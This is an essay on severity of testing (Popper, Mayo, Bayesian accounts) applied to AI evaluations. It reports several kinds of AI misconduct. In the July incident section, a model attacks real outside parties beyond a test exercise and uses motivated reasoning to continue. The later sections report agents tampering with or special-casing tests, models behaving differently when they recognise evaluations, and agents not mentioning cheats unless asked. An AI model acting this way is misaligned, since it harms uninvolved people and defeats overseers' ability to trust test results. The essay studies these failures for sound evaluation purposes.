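The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), involved both assumptions. The researchers gave increasingly large puzzles to models that write out their reasoning before answering. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were allowed to write more. The researchers inferred that the models' reasoning had fundamental limits.

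Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named an AI model as its first author. Lawsen later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. The paper argued that the models had run out of room to write their answers, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people had to cross a river under certain restrictions. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it.

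The first objection can be checked with arithmetic. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If writing down a move takes about ten tokens (the fragments of text that models produce), a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs but not for 13. The models began to fail with far fewer discs, so the token limit cannot be the whole explanation.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) then repeated two of the puzzles. Given only river puzzles that had solutions, the models easily solved some with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which take 255 moves. Blaming the test was therefore right for the river puzzles but only partly right for the Tower of Hanoi. Both rescues met Popper's standard, because each led to a new test it could have failed.

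A third assumption, that failing a long puzzle shows an inability to reason, received less attention. Suppose a model uses the correct method but gets one move in a thousand wrong. It would complete 8 discs without a mistake 77% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time, and 15 discs practically never. We would therefore expect a small, constant error rate to produce a sudden collapse in accuracy too.

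Later work supports this explanation. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task With Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) divided a 20-disc puzzle into single moves and had copies of a model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Models have also improved a lot. GPT-6-Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 research calculations in physics, which would be hard to reconcile with the limits that people read into the 2025 puzzle results.

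### Whether a model behaves in a test as it would in use

Testing a claim about what a model will do requires a further assumption that the model behaves during the test as it would in ordinary use. This assumption may fail if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises the test or behaves as if it did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers claims about what a model will do much harder to test than claims about what it can do.

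Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from real conversations in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 records of both. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer studies examine what models write in their reasoning during a task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models through simulated security exercises for AISI. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, so the measured rate of recognition depends heavily on the method.

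A model may also say that its surroundings are fake without saying what the test is for. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models did so in less than 10%. These statements were true in the exercises, but OpenAI also found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were in real use. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore not strong evidence that it is.

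These two kinds of awareness can distort results in opposite directions. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual. If evaluators explain away every bad result by the first effect and every good result by the second, no result can count for or against the model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

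### Replaying the July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of AI models with an exercise in which the model has to obtain a hidden piece of data. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

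Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". This suggested a fairly innocent explanation, that the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers still did not know "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario". If the model had made this mistake, clear information that the maintainer was a real outsider should have stopped the attack.

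Järviniemi and colleagues tested this prediction by replaying the incident without internet access while another program simulated the results of the model's actions. On long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's record of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

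Once it had about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. On Mayo's account, the claim that it would continue more than 88% of the time under these conditions has a severity of about 0.96. The researchers counted preparations for an attack as continuing, so it did not necessarily complete an attack in every run.

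The model probably did not ignore the summary. In another version of the replay, the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Those 3 runs are worrying, but the drop shows that changes to the summary could affect the model's behaviour.

The replay is therefore strong evidence that Mythos 5 did not merely lack information. But the model may still have kept concluding, against the evidence, that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this when they asked it whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used AI coding tools. Many human programmers use them, so the file hardly favours either answer, and its Bayes factor is close to 1. Some answers treated the agreement between independent sources as a sign of a good simulation. All the clearly invalid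 arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue with its task. They call this motivated reasoning, though they had no access to the details of the model's training and could only guess at the cause.

The test also has weaknesses. Other models attacked after stating that an attack would harm a real person, but for some of them this discrepancy nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real. In the replay, unlike in July, the maintainer was in fact simulated. GPT-6 Astra noticed this so often that the researchers excluded it from the main analysis, but they judged that their main findings about Mythos 5 still held.

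Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the eight models through 100 other simulated exercises to find out whether the July incident was unusual. The table shows how often each model tried to attack an outside party, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Attempted an attack | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
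| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. The low attack rate could therefore mean that Anthropic had fixed the problem, or that the models had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic met a similar difficulty when it replicated a separate incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true, Anthropic was cautious about applying the result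 to the real world.

Some of the other low rates have different explanations. GPT-5.5 never attacked, mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack where doing so was easier. Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning that it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, and it might have attacked more often with more space.

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, so the formula for clean trials gives the claim "it attacks less than 1% of the time" a severity of 0.95. That figure is too high, because the formula assumes independent runs and the researchers ran each exercise three times. It also applies only to simulated exercises. The model might behave differently when it suspects a test, and a thousand more runs of the same kind would not show whether it does.

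A more useful experiment would change whether the model recognises that it is being tested and check whether its behaviour changes too. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activity to suppress that recognition. The model returned to its ordinary style even when the prompt indicated a test. However, they had trained the model to recognise tests, and the recognition may be harder to suppress in a model that has learned it in its own way.

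## Whether it matters how tests were chosen and reported

Critics can look for a false assumption only if they know what the testers did, and a report may leave part of that out. Suppose two teams study whether the hospital's chatbot reduces prescribing errors and write identical reports. Both report a drop in errors that would arise by luck only 5% of the time if the chatbot made no difference. The first team had planned this comparison and made no others. The second compared twenty outcomes, including length of stay and nurses' overtime, and reported only the best result. People who accept both reports as accurate can still disagree about whether the second team's test was less severe.

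### Counting the analyses nobody reported

On Mayo's account, it was much less severe, because severity depends on the whole procedure, including the nineteen comparisons missing from the report. If the chatbot makes no difference to any of the twenty outcomes, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The planned comparison therefore has a severity of 0.95, and the selected one only 0.36. A selected result could still have high severity if it were more extreme. If the best of the twenty had only a one in 1,000 chance of arising by luck in a single comparison, luck would produce a result that extreme in 2% of such searches, and the severity would be 0.98.

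A team can also give itself extra chances at a significant result by testing its data repeatedly as they come in and stopping once it gets one. Statisticians call this optional stopping. The table compares the chance of at least one false positive, with each test at the 5% level, for separate tests and for tests repeated after each equal addition to one set of normally distributed data.

| Number of tests or looks | Independent tests | Looks at accumulating data |
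|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |

Repeated looks at accumulating data raise the false rejection rate less than the same number of independent tests would, because each look shares most of its data with the last. But Mayo points out that a team that keeps collecting data and testing until it can reject the hypothesis is certain to do so eventually, even if the hypothesis is true. She does not object to stopping early in itself. Statisticians who run trials in stages set a stricter threshold beforehand. With five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false rejection rate at 5%.

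### Why a Bayesian may ignore the search

Under the likelihood principle, the evidence is the same whether the experimenters fixed the sample size in advance or stopped when they liked. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayes factor is the same either way. The principle has some appeal, because it seems odd that two teams' identical records of the same hundred patients should support different conclusions because one team would have carried on after a disappointing result.

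The twenty comparisons are a harder case, because the second team has not published all its data. A Bayesian who knows about the search should treat the team's choice of which result to report as part of the evidence. Suppose a real reduction in prescribing errors would be significant 80% of the time, and the team picks at random among its significant results. The team is then 16 times as likely to report fewer prescribing errors if the chatbot reduces them as if it does not. A significant result from the planned comparison has the same Bayes factor, because when the reduction is significant, the team is equally likely to report one of the other nineteen results instead whether or not the chatbot reduces prescribing errors.

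The search matters far more to the claim that the chatbot improves something. If it improves just one of the twenty outcomes, the team will find at least one significant result about 92% of the time, compared with 64% if it improves nothing, so the Bayes factor is only 1.4. A hospital that already had good reason to expect fewer prescribing errors can therefore take the result more or less at face value, but one that got the idea from the report should not. A Bayesian would express this difference by assigning the claim a lower prior probability in the second case.

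Mayo rejects this remedy. In her example, a drug trial finds no benefit, so the researcher searches the data by age, sex, employment and so on until some group of patients appears to have done better. Mayo's objection is that the search was likely to find such a group even if the drug did nothing, not that a benefit for this group is hard to believe. The calculation above supports her when the claim came from the search, but not when somebody already had reason to test it.

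She also argues that a researcher who can stop at will can always obtain strong Bayes factor evidence against a true hypothesis. This is correct if the researcher compares the hypothesis with whichever alternative fits the data best. A result two standard errors from zero then gives a Bayes factor of 7.4, and a researcher who keeps collecting data can eventually reach any figure. But if the researcher fixes the alternative beforehand, the limit on misleading Bayes factors holds however many times they check the data, so the chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 against a true hypothesis is at most 5%. Bayesians can therefore protect against optional stopping, but their readers need to know what they fixed in advance, which is irrelevant to the evidence under the likelihood principle.

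Mayo proposes that people who report Bayes factors should also report how severely the claim was tested. Some regulators already do something similar, using simulations to estimate how often a Bayesian trial design would produce a false positive.

### Leaving the correction to critics

Popper's formulas, which have no term for unreported tests, would give the two hospital teams the same score. Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* that Popper would have accepted this. On Rubin's reading, researchers' private reasons for choosing a result are a matter of psychology, and even Popper's demand for sincere tests is a public rule. The result must be improbable given background knowledge, and the test should set the claim against an accepted rival that predicts something else. A result that researchers picked because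 it looked good can meet both conditions.

Popper did not assume that scientists were unbiased. If a scientist was biased towards a pet theory, he expected colleagues, or else the next generation, to be eager to refute it. He called this the "friendly-hostile cooperation of scientists". Mayo objects that this leaves readers, who have their own biases, to do a job that an account of statistics was supposed to do.

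Criticism can be very effective against selective reporting. If another hospital repeats only the comparison of prescribing errors, a false finding has a 5% chance of passing again, however many outcomes the first researchers tried. Until someone repeats the comparison, though, the selected result scores as high on Popper's measure as the planned one.

The measure also depends on which statement counts as the result. If the chatbot makes no difference, the probability that "prescribing errors fell significantly" is 5%, but the probability that "at least one of twenty outcomes improved significantly" is 64%, which fails Popper's condition that the result be less probable than one half. Critics who don't know about the other nineteen outcomes can't know that the second statement also describes the result.

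### Whether data can test a claim built from them

Philosophers debated claims made to fit the evidence long before anyone worried about unreported analyses. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, introduces the problem with the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, but their calls were weak evidence because they came after the first news reports. The investigators also worked backwards from what they knew, but their evidence was strong. A number on a piece of mangled steel led them to the man who had rented the van.

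In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory earns special credit by predicting facts in advance, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the uninformed. John Worrall, a philosopher in Popper's tradition, agreed with Mill that timing is irrelevant. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and it still supported his theory. Worrall thought support depends on whether the theorist used the fact to construct the theory. If so, the fact could not have counted against the theory, so it does not support the theory.

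Mayo thinks this confuses two probabilities. A claim built to fit the data is certain to pass, but that does not mean a false claim is likely to pass. When she averages her logic students' exam scores and gets 1121, the claim that their average is 1121 is certain to pass because it has to be true. A pollster who finds that 45% of a sample approve of the president, and infers that 42% to 48% of the country do, has also built the claim from the data, but the method gives a wrong range only about 5% of the time. A psychic who fails a test and then explains that the powers don't work in front of sceptics, however, has used a method that would save the claim to have powers whether or not it was true.

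These examples refute Worrall's rule as a general requirement. The astronomers of 1919 broke it too, since they used the eclipse photographs both to correct for changes of scale and to estimate how far the starlight had bent. Predicting a result beforehand doesn't guarantee a good test, because an observer who knows the prediction may read the measurements as closer to it than they are.

But critics need to know more to apply Mayo's standard. Under Worrall's rule, they need to know only which facts were used to construct a theory, and even that can be disputed. Worrall and the philosopher Ronald Giere disagreed about Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which matched the known pattern of light at a straight edge. Giere thought Fresnel had refused to consider any theory that did not give this pattern, while Worrall thought Fresnel had not used the pattern to construct his theory. Mayo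 answers that the theory's accuracy is what counted. It matched 115 of 125 measurements to within a hundredth of a millimetre, which would be very improbable if it were badly wrong. To apply her standard more generally, though, critics need to know how someone arrived at a claim and how often that method would go wrong.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration gives critics some of this information, because they can compare the report with a dated plan. According to Rubin, the psychologist Daniël Lakens sees the purpose of preregistration as letting others judge how severe a test was. Readers of the second hospital team's plan would have seen that it listed twenty comparisons. But preregistration does not make a weak test severe, since the pharmacist could have preregistered twenty easy questions about adult doses.

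Rubin accepts that preregistration helps people judge severity in Mayo's sense if researchers follow the plan exactly. But he finds that about three-quarters of preregistered studies across five fields departed from their plans at least once, and leading supporters of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison".

In Rubin's example, a researcher preregisters Student's t-test, which assumes that measurements vary equally in both groups. The data show that they don't, so the researcher switches to Welch's t-test, which does not need the assumption. This is sensible, but Rubin argues that unexpected problems in other samples would lead the researcher to other tests. Nobody knows how many other tests there would be, so nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure would produce a false positive. He concludes that preregistration does not help readers judge the procedure's severity.

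This argument has a gap. The formula that gives 0.64 for twenty tests assumes that all of them have a chance to produce a false positive in the same study. A researcher who has good reasons to switch tests and report only the new one has one chance of a false positive per study. If each test gives a false positive in 5% of the studies where the researcher would use it, the procedure as a whole also has a 5% false positive rate, however many tests are available. That rate rises if researchers are more likely to switch when switching helps their claim.

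Readers often cannot rule that out, so Rubin is right that the error rate is uncertain. But the plan shows them which changes to examine. They can also ask for the planned analysis, and if they accept the claim only when it passes both analyses, their false positive rate cannot be higher than with the planned analysis alone. This is less helpful when, as with the t-test, the researcher abandoned the plan because it was unsound. Lakens recommends checking how the result changes under other defensible analyses. Readers can also do this without preregistration, but then they don't know which analysis the researcher planned.

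Rubin also worries that preregistration will make researchers stick to bad plans, and that readers will give a lucky guess the credit due to a good theory. Both may happen, but neither would reduce what readers know about how the researcher chose the test.

### Entering many models and publishing one

AI companies can select results on a large scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

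A version's measured score depends partly on luck, so the version with the highest score has probably been lucky. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the margin of error. This is true, but choosing the best score favors copies whose scores were raised by that error. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% margins, a company that entered 27 identical copies and published the best score would overstate the model's strength by about 21 points on average.

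The effect shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It says the larger gains in the paper come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures conflict, since more versions should produce a larger gain, so neither is a good guide to the real leaderboard. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

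LMArena argues, reasonably, that a leaderboard should help companies find their best model. Choosing a better version is not a bias if the company then releases it. But in April 2025, LMArena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Since September 2025, the leaderboard has marked a model's score as preliminary if the company tested the model anonymously before release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. This works well against lucky scores, because the new votes test only one version, so the number of others the company tried no longer matters. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every private score. LMArena is now called Arena, and its rules as of April 2026,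 *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions privately and withdraw them.

New votes cannot correct for a model's being tailored to the voters. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of leaderboard data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects, fairly, that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure gains with human voters. The result is still a reason to treat a high score as better evidence that people on the site like a model's answers than that the model is better in general.

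### When a model has already seen the questions

Developers train language models on text that may include the questions and answers of a later test. Suppose a developer claims that a model can solve at least 80% of problems of a certain kind, but it can solve only 60% of new ones. On a hundred new problems, the model would score 80 or more less than once in 10,000 tries. If it had memorised the answers to half of them, it would score 80 or more about 56% of the time. Memorisation would turn a very severe test into one about as good as a coin toss, even though the questions and marking were the same.

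By Mayo's distinction, the contaminated score is still excellent evidence that the model can answer those hundred questions, just as the exam scores were excellent evidence about the students in her class. But a buyer usually wants to know how the model would do on questions it has not seen, and the score is poor evidence of that. Unpublished problems, like the fifty physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, avoid this difficulty as long as they stay out of the training data.

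### Developers who test their own claims

A developer that tests its own product hopes it will pass, but neither Popper nor Mayo counts that hope against the test. As Rubin notes, Mayo agrees that it does not matter if bias influences how someone designs a test procedure. She is concerned with how bias affects the way they carry it out. Under Arena's rules, a developer that tests a model before release sees the score privately and may withdraw the model. After release, the developer cannot stop a test once voting has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The test is therefore more severe after release, even though the developer's hopes are the same.

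Some evaluators of AI systems, including the researchers who checked thirteen AuditBench models, now fix their standards in advance, as R-BED requires. This stops them from moving the threshold after seeing the results, but it doesn't limit how many times they can run the test. If a developer runs a series of 300 independent trials ten times and reports only a series with no failures, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing, and the severity of the test of "the failure rate is below 1%" falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The developer therefore also has to state in advance how many series it will run, and someone else should keep the count.

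## One claim about an AI agent, scored by each account

Critics who count a developer's runs from outside can learn how many tests there were, but not how likely each was to expose a fault. We invented the case below so that we could set every quantity and see how each one affects the result.

A company sells an AI agent that writes software. The agent works on a task until its program passes a set of automatic tests. The company claims that the agent never tampers with these tests, meaning that it never edits, deletes or disables them when told not to. The rival hypothesis is that it tampers in 20% of the tasks it cannot solve honestly, and in no others.

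An evaluator could run a broad test of 300 ordinary tasks, six of which the agent cannot solve, or a targeted test of only 20 tasks, all unsolvable. Either way, the claim passes if the evaluator finds no tampering. If the rival is true, the agent has an 80% chance of leaving the tests alone in each unsolvable task. The probability of a false pass is therefore

broad test: 0.8⁶ = 0.26

targeted test: 0.8²⁰ = 0.012

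The targeted test is much more severe, although it has one fifteenth as many tasks. The evaluator would need about 1,000 ordinary tasks to match its severity.

The broad test does support a different claim, that the agent tampers in less than 1% of ordinary tasks. On Mayo's account, 300 clean tasks give this claim a severity of 0.95. But the claim is also consistent with the rival, which implies a rate of 0.4%, because 2% of ordinary tasks are unsolvable and the agent tampers in a fifth of those. At that rate, a customer with 10,000 tasks would receive about 40 programs whose tests the agent had tampered with.

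Evaluators already use tests like the targeted one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automatic tests of existing programming problems so that no correct program could pass. For example, a test for a program that recognises prime numbers might require it to classify 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the written specification, so any pass meant that an agent had cheated.

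Cheating in this sense is broader than tampering. Some agents edited the tests, while others left the tests alone and wrote programs that gave the wrong answer in exactly the case the test checked, which programmers call special-casing. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave 180 such tasks to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which passed 39, every time by special-casing. Each of those passes would refute the claim that the agent never cheats, but not the claim that it never tampers with the tests.

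### Two ways for a false claim to pass

The figures of 0.26 and 0.012 assume that the evaluator notices all tampering and that nothing else goes wrong. To drop these assumptions, let

- n be the number of tasks that could draw out the fault,
- r be the probability that such a task does draw it out, if the agent has it,
- d be the probability that the evaluator detects the fault when it appears, and
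- q be the probability that a failed assumption makes the whole test pass, for instance because the agent recognises the test and behaves well throughout.

A single task exposes the fault with probability rd, and misses it with probability 1 − rd. If the tasks are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − rd)ⁿ. A false claim can therefore pass because an assumption failed (probability q), or because the assumptions held (probability 1 − q) and every task missed the fault. Adding the two gives

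P(false pass) = q + (1 − q)(1 − rd)ⁿ

The table applies this to the targeted test, where r is 0.2.

| Version of the targeted test | Probability of a false pass |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, all tampering detected, no failed assumption | 0.012 |
| 20 tasks, half of the tampering detected | 0.12 |
| 43 tasks, half of the tampering detected | 0.011 |
| 20 tasks, 30% chance that the agent recognises the test | 0.31 |
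| 1,000 tasks, 30% chance that the agent recognises the test | 0.30 |

More tasks can make up for poor detection, but they cannot bring the probability of a false pass below q. If q is more than about 0.25, the targeted test is less severe than a broad test that the agent cannot recognise. This is a realistic worry, since twenty impossible tasks in a row look more like a test than three hundred ordinary ones do. The evaluator could hide the twenty among ordinary tasks, which would leave n unchanged but might reduce q.

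The probability of a false pass depends on whether the agent recognises the test as a whole or one task at a time. If it has a separate 30% chance of recognising each task, r falls from 0.2 to 0.14 and q stays at zero. The probability of a false pass is then only 0.05, and more tasks would reduce it further.

### Where the values could come from

The ingenuity of the arrangement mostly affects r, the accuracy of the results affects d, and the auxiliary assumptions affect q. Effort affects n, the easiest of the four to report.

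The rate r describes an agent under particular conditions. In Ghosh's tests, Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 22 of 60 unsolvable tasks under ordinary instructions. It cheated in 6 of the same tasks with an added sentence saying that the session was recorded, and in 1 with a sentence forbidding it to special-case tests. An evaluator who ran twenty tasks with the sentence forbidding special-casing would have seen no cheating about 71% of the time. That result would be a fair guide for customers who also used the sentence, but it would badly mislead those who didn't. Zhong and colleagues saw an even larger effect in OpenAI's GPT-5, whose cheating rate on one set of problems fell from 92% to 1% with stricter instructions.

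The rate also differs between agents. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, cheated in 5 of Ghosh's 180 tasks. An agent with that rate would complete 20 tasks without cheating 57% of the time, and an evaluator would need 159 tasks to make a false pass as unlikely as in the invented case.

Planted faults can help estimate r. An evaluator could train an agent to tamper and see how often the arrangement draws out the tampering. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this check a positive control and says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Even a reported rate may be too high for the agent under test, if that agent recognises tests and the trained one does not. What an automated auditor draws out can also depend on the context it receives, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which includes an audit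 for almost exactly this kind of cheating.

Detection is easier to measure, because on an unsolvable task the evaluator knows that every pass is a cheat. Ghosh collected 55 cheats from three models. Fixed rules applied to the record of each session caught 27, close to the halved detection rate in the table. An AI judge caught all 55, even when it read only the agent's final report. Every agent that had cheated admitted the special case when Ghosh asked for a report, whereas Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had never mentioned it unasked. Asking for a report therefore made detection almost perfect, but it would not work on an agent that lies.

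Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on changes to large software projects, where some agents gave plausible excuses for what they had done. These figures cover only successful cheating, so they exclude any agent that edited a test and still failed.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Ghosh's judge flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, a rate that would produce about seven flags in the broad test even if the agent never tampered. Someone would have to check each flag before declaring the claim had failed. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, reports both the share of misbehaviour a monitor misses (1 − d) and its false alarm rate.

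Nobody has a comparable way to measure q. Evaluators can count how often agents remark that they are being tested, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does for a preview of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An agent made such a remark in one of Ghosh's 570 main runs. But Ghosh had no access to the models' private reasoning, and Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote no visible text, so the low count is weak evidence of how often they recognised the test.

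Recognising a test does not always change an agent's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. In the formula, q is the probability that the agent recognises the test and behaves better because of it, which may be much lower than the probability of recognition alone.

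The targeted test also assumes that an agent will respond to a contradictory task the same way it responds to one that is too hard. The test's tasks are unsolvable because somebody made a test contradict the specification, whereas the tasks an agent fails in ordinary use are often just too hard. An agent might report a contradiction honestly but still tamper when it runs out of ideas, and it would then pass all twenty tasks. An evaluator could check for this by adding tasks that are merely too difficult for the agent.

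### The scores side by side

Now suppose that q is zero and that the evaluator would detect any tampering but finds none in either test. The evaluator initially considers the claim and the rival equally probable.

| | Broad test | Targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the probability of a false pass | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Bayes factor for the claim over the rival | 3.8 | 87 |
| Popper's E | 0.23 | 0.33 |
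| Probability of a clean result beforehand | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The top row corresponds to Mayo's severity, because any detected tampering fits "never tampers" worse than a clean result does. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) describes this quantity as one minus the p-value of a test whose null hypothesis is that the claim is false.

Strictly, the severity of 0.99 applies to the claim that the agent tampers in less than 20% of tasks like these, not to the claim that it never tampers. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI evaluation, similarly reports a 95% upper limit of 13.9% after no events in 20 cases, rather than a true rate of zero. The same limit would apply to the targeted test. For the six unsolvable tasks in the broad test, the limit is 39%.

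The Bayes factor is again 1 divided by the probability of a false pass. A pass raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 79% on the broad test and to 99% on the targeted one. A less absolute claim would gain much weaker support. If the company claimed only that the agent tampers in 10% of unsolvable tasks, a pass on the targeted test would favour that claim over the rival by (0.9/0.8)²⁰, or about 11 to 1.

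Kaur uses the general form of this ratio to argue that a test's value depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to it, not on how often it produces bad behaviour. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean answers to prompts that draw out the harm once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe model and once in 2,000 from a safe one.

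Both tests fail Popper's condition that the result be less probable than one half beforehand, as the pharmacist's questions about children's doses did. Even for the targeted test, the probability of a clean result is (1 + 0.012)/2, or 0.506. A better test could not solve the problem, as we can see from an inequality that Popper gives in a footnote:

p(e,b) ≥ p(e,hb) × p(h,b)

If the claim guarantees the result, p(e,hb) is 1, so the result is at least as probable as the claim was before the test. For an evaluator who starts at even odds, p(e,b) is therefore at least one half and E is at most one third. If the evaluator instead gave the claim a prior probability of 40%, a clean result would have a probability of 0.41 in the targeted test and 0.56 in the broad one, so only the targeted test would meet the condition.

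The targeted test ranks first by every score, because each score depends only on the probability of a false pass once the prior odds are fixed. The size of its advantage varies. Its score is 23 times the broad test's by the Bayes factor, but only about 1.3 times in the top row and 1.5 times by Popper's E.

### If the agent tampers only in long tasks

Under a different rival, the agent tampers in 20% of the long tasks it cannot solve and never in short ones. Three of the six unsolvable tasks in the broad test happen to be long. All twenty in the targeted test are short, because the evaluator found short tasks easier to write. The last column shows a revised targeted test with ten short tasks and ten long ones.

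| | Broad test | Targeted test | Revised targeted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a false pass | 0.51 | 1 | 0.11 |
| One minus that probability | 0.49 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Bayes factor | 2.0 | 1 | 9.3 |
| Popper's E | 0.14 | 0 | 0.29 |

The original targeted test has gone from excellent to worthless, although its tasks and results have not changed. The revised version still has a false-pass probability of 0.012 against the original rival, so it is the better choice for anyone who has thought of both rivals.

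Someone choosing between the original two tests without knowing which rival is true needs a way to combine the scores. On Mayo's account, the targeted test does not probe for tampering in long tasks, however well it does against the other rival. A Bayesian would average each test's false-pass probabilities, weighting each by the probability of the corresponding rival. The targeted test then scores better only if the original rival is at least about twice as probable as the new one.

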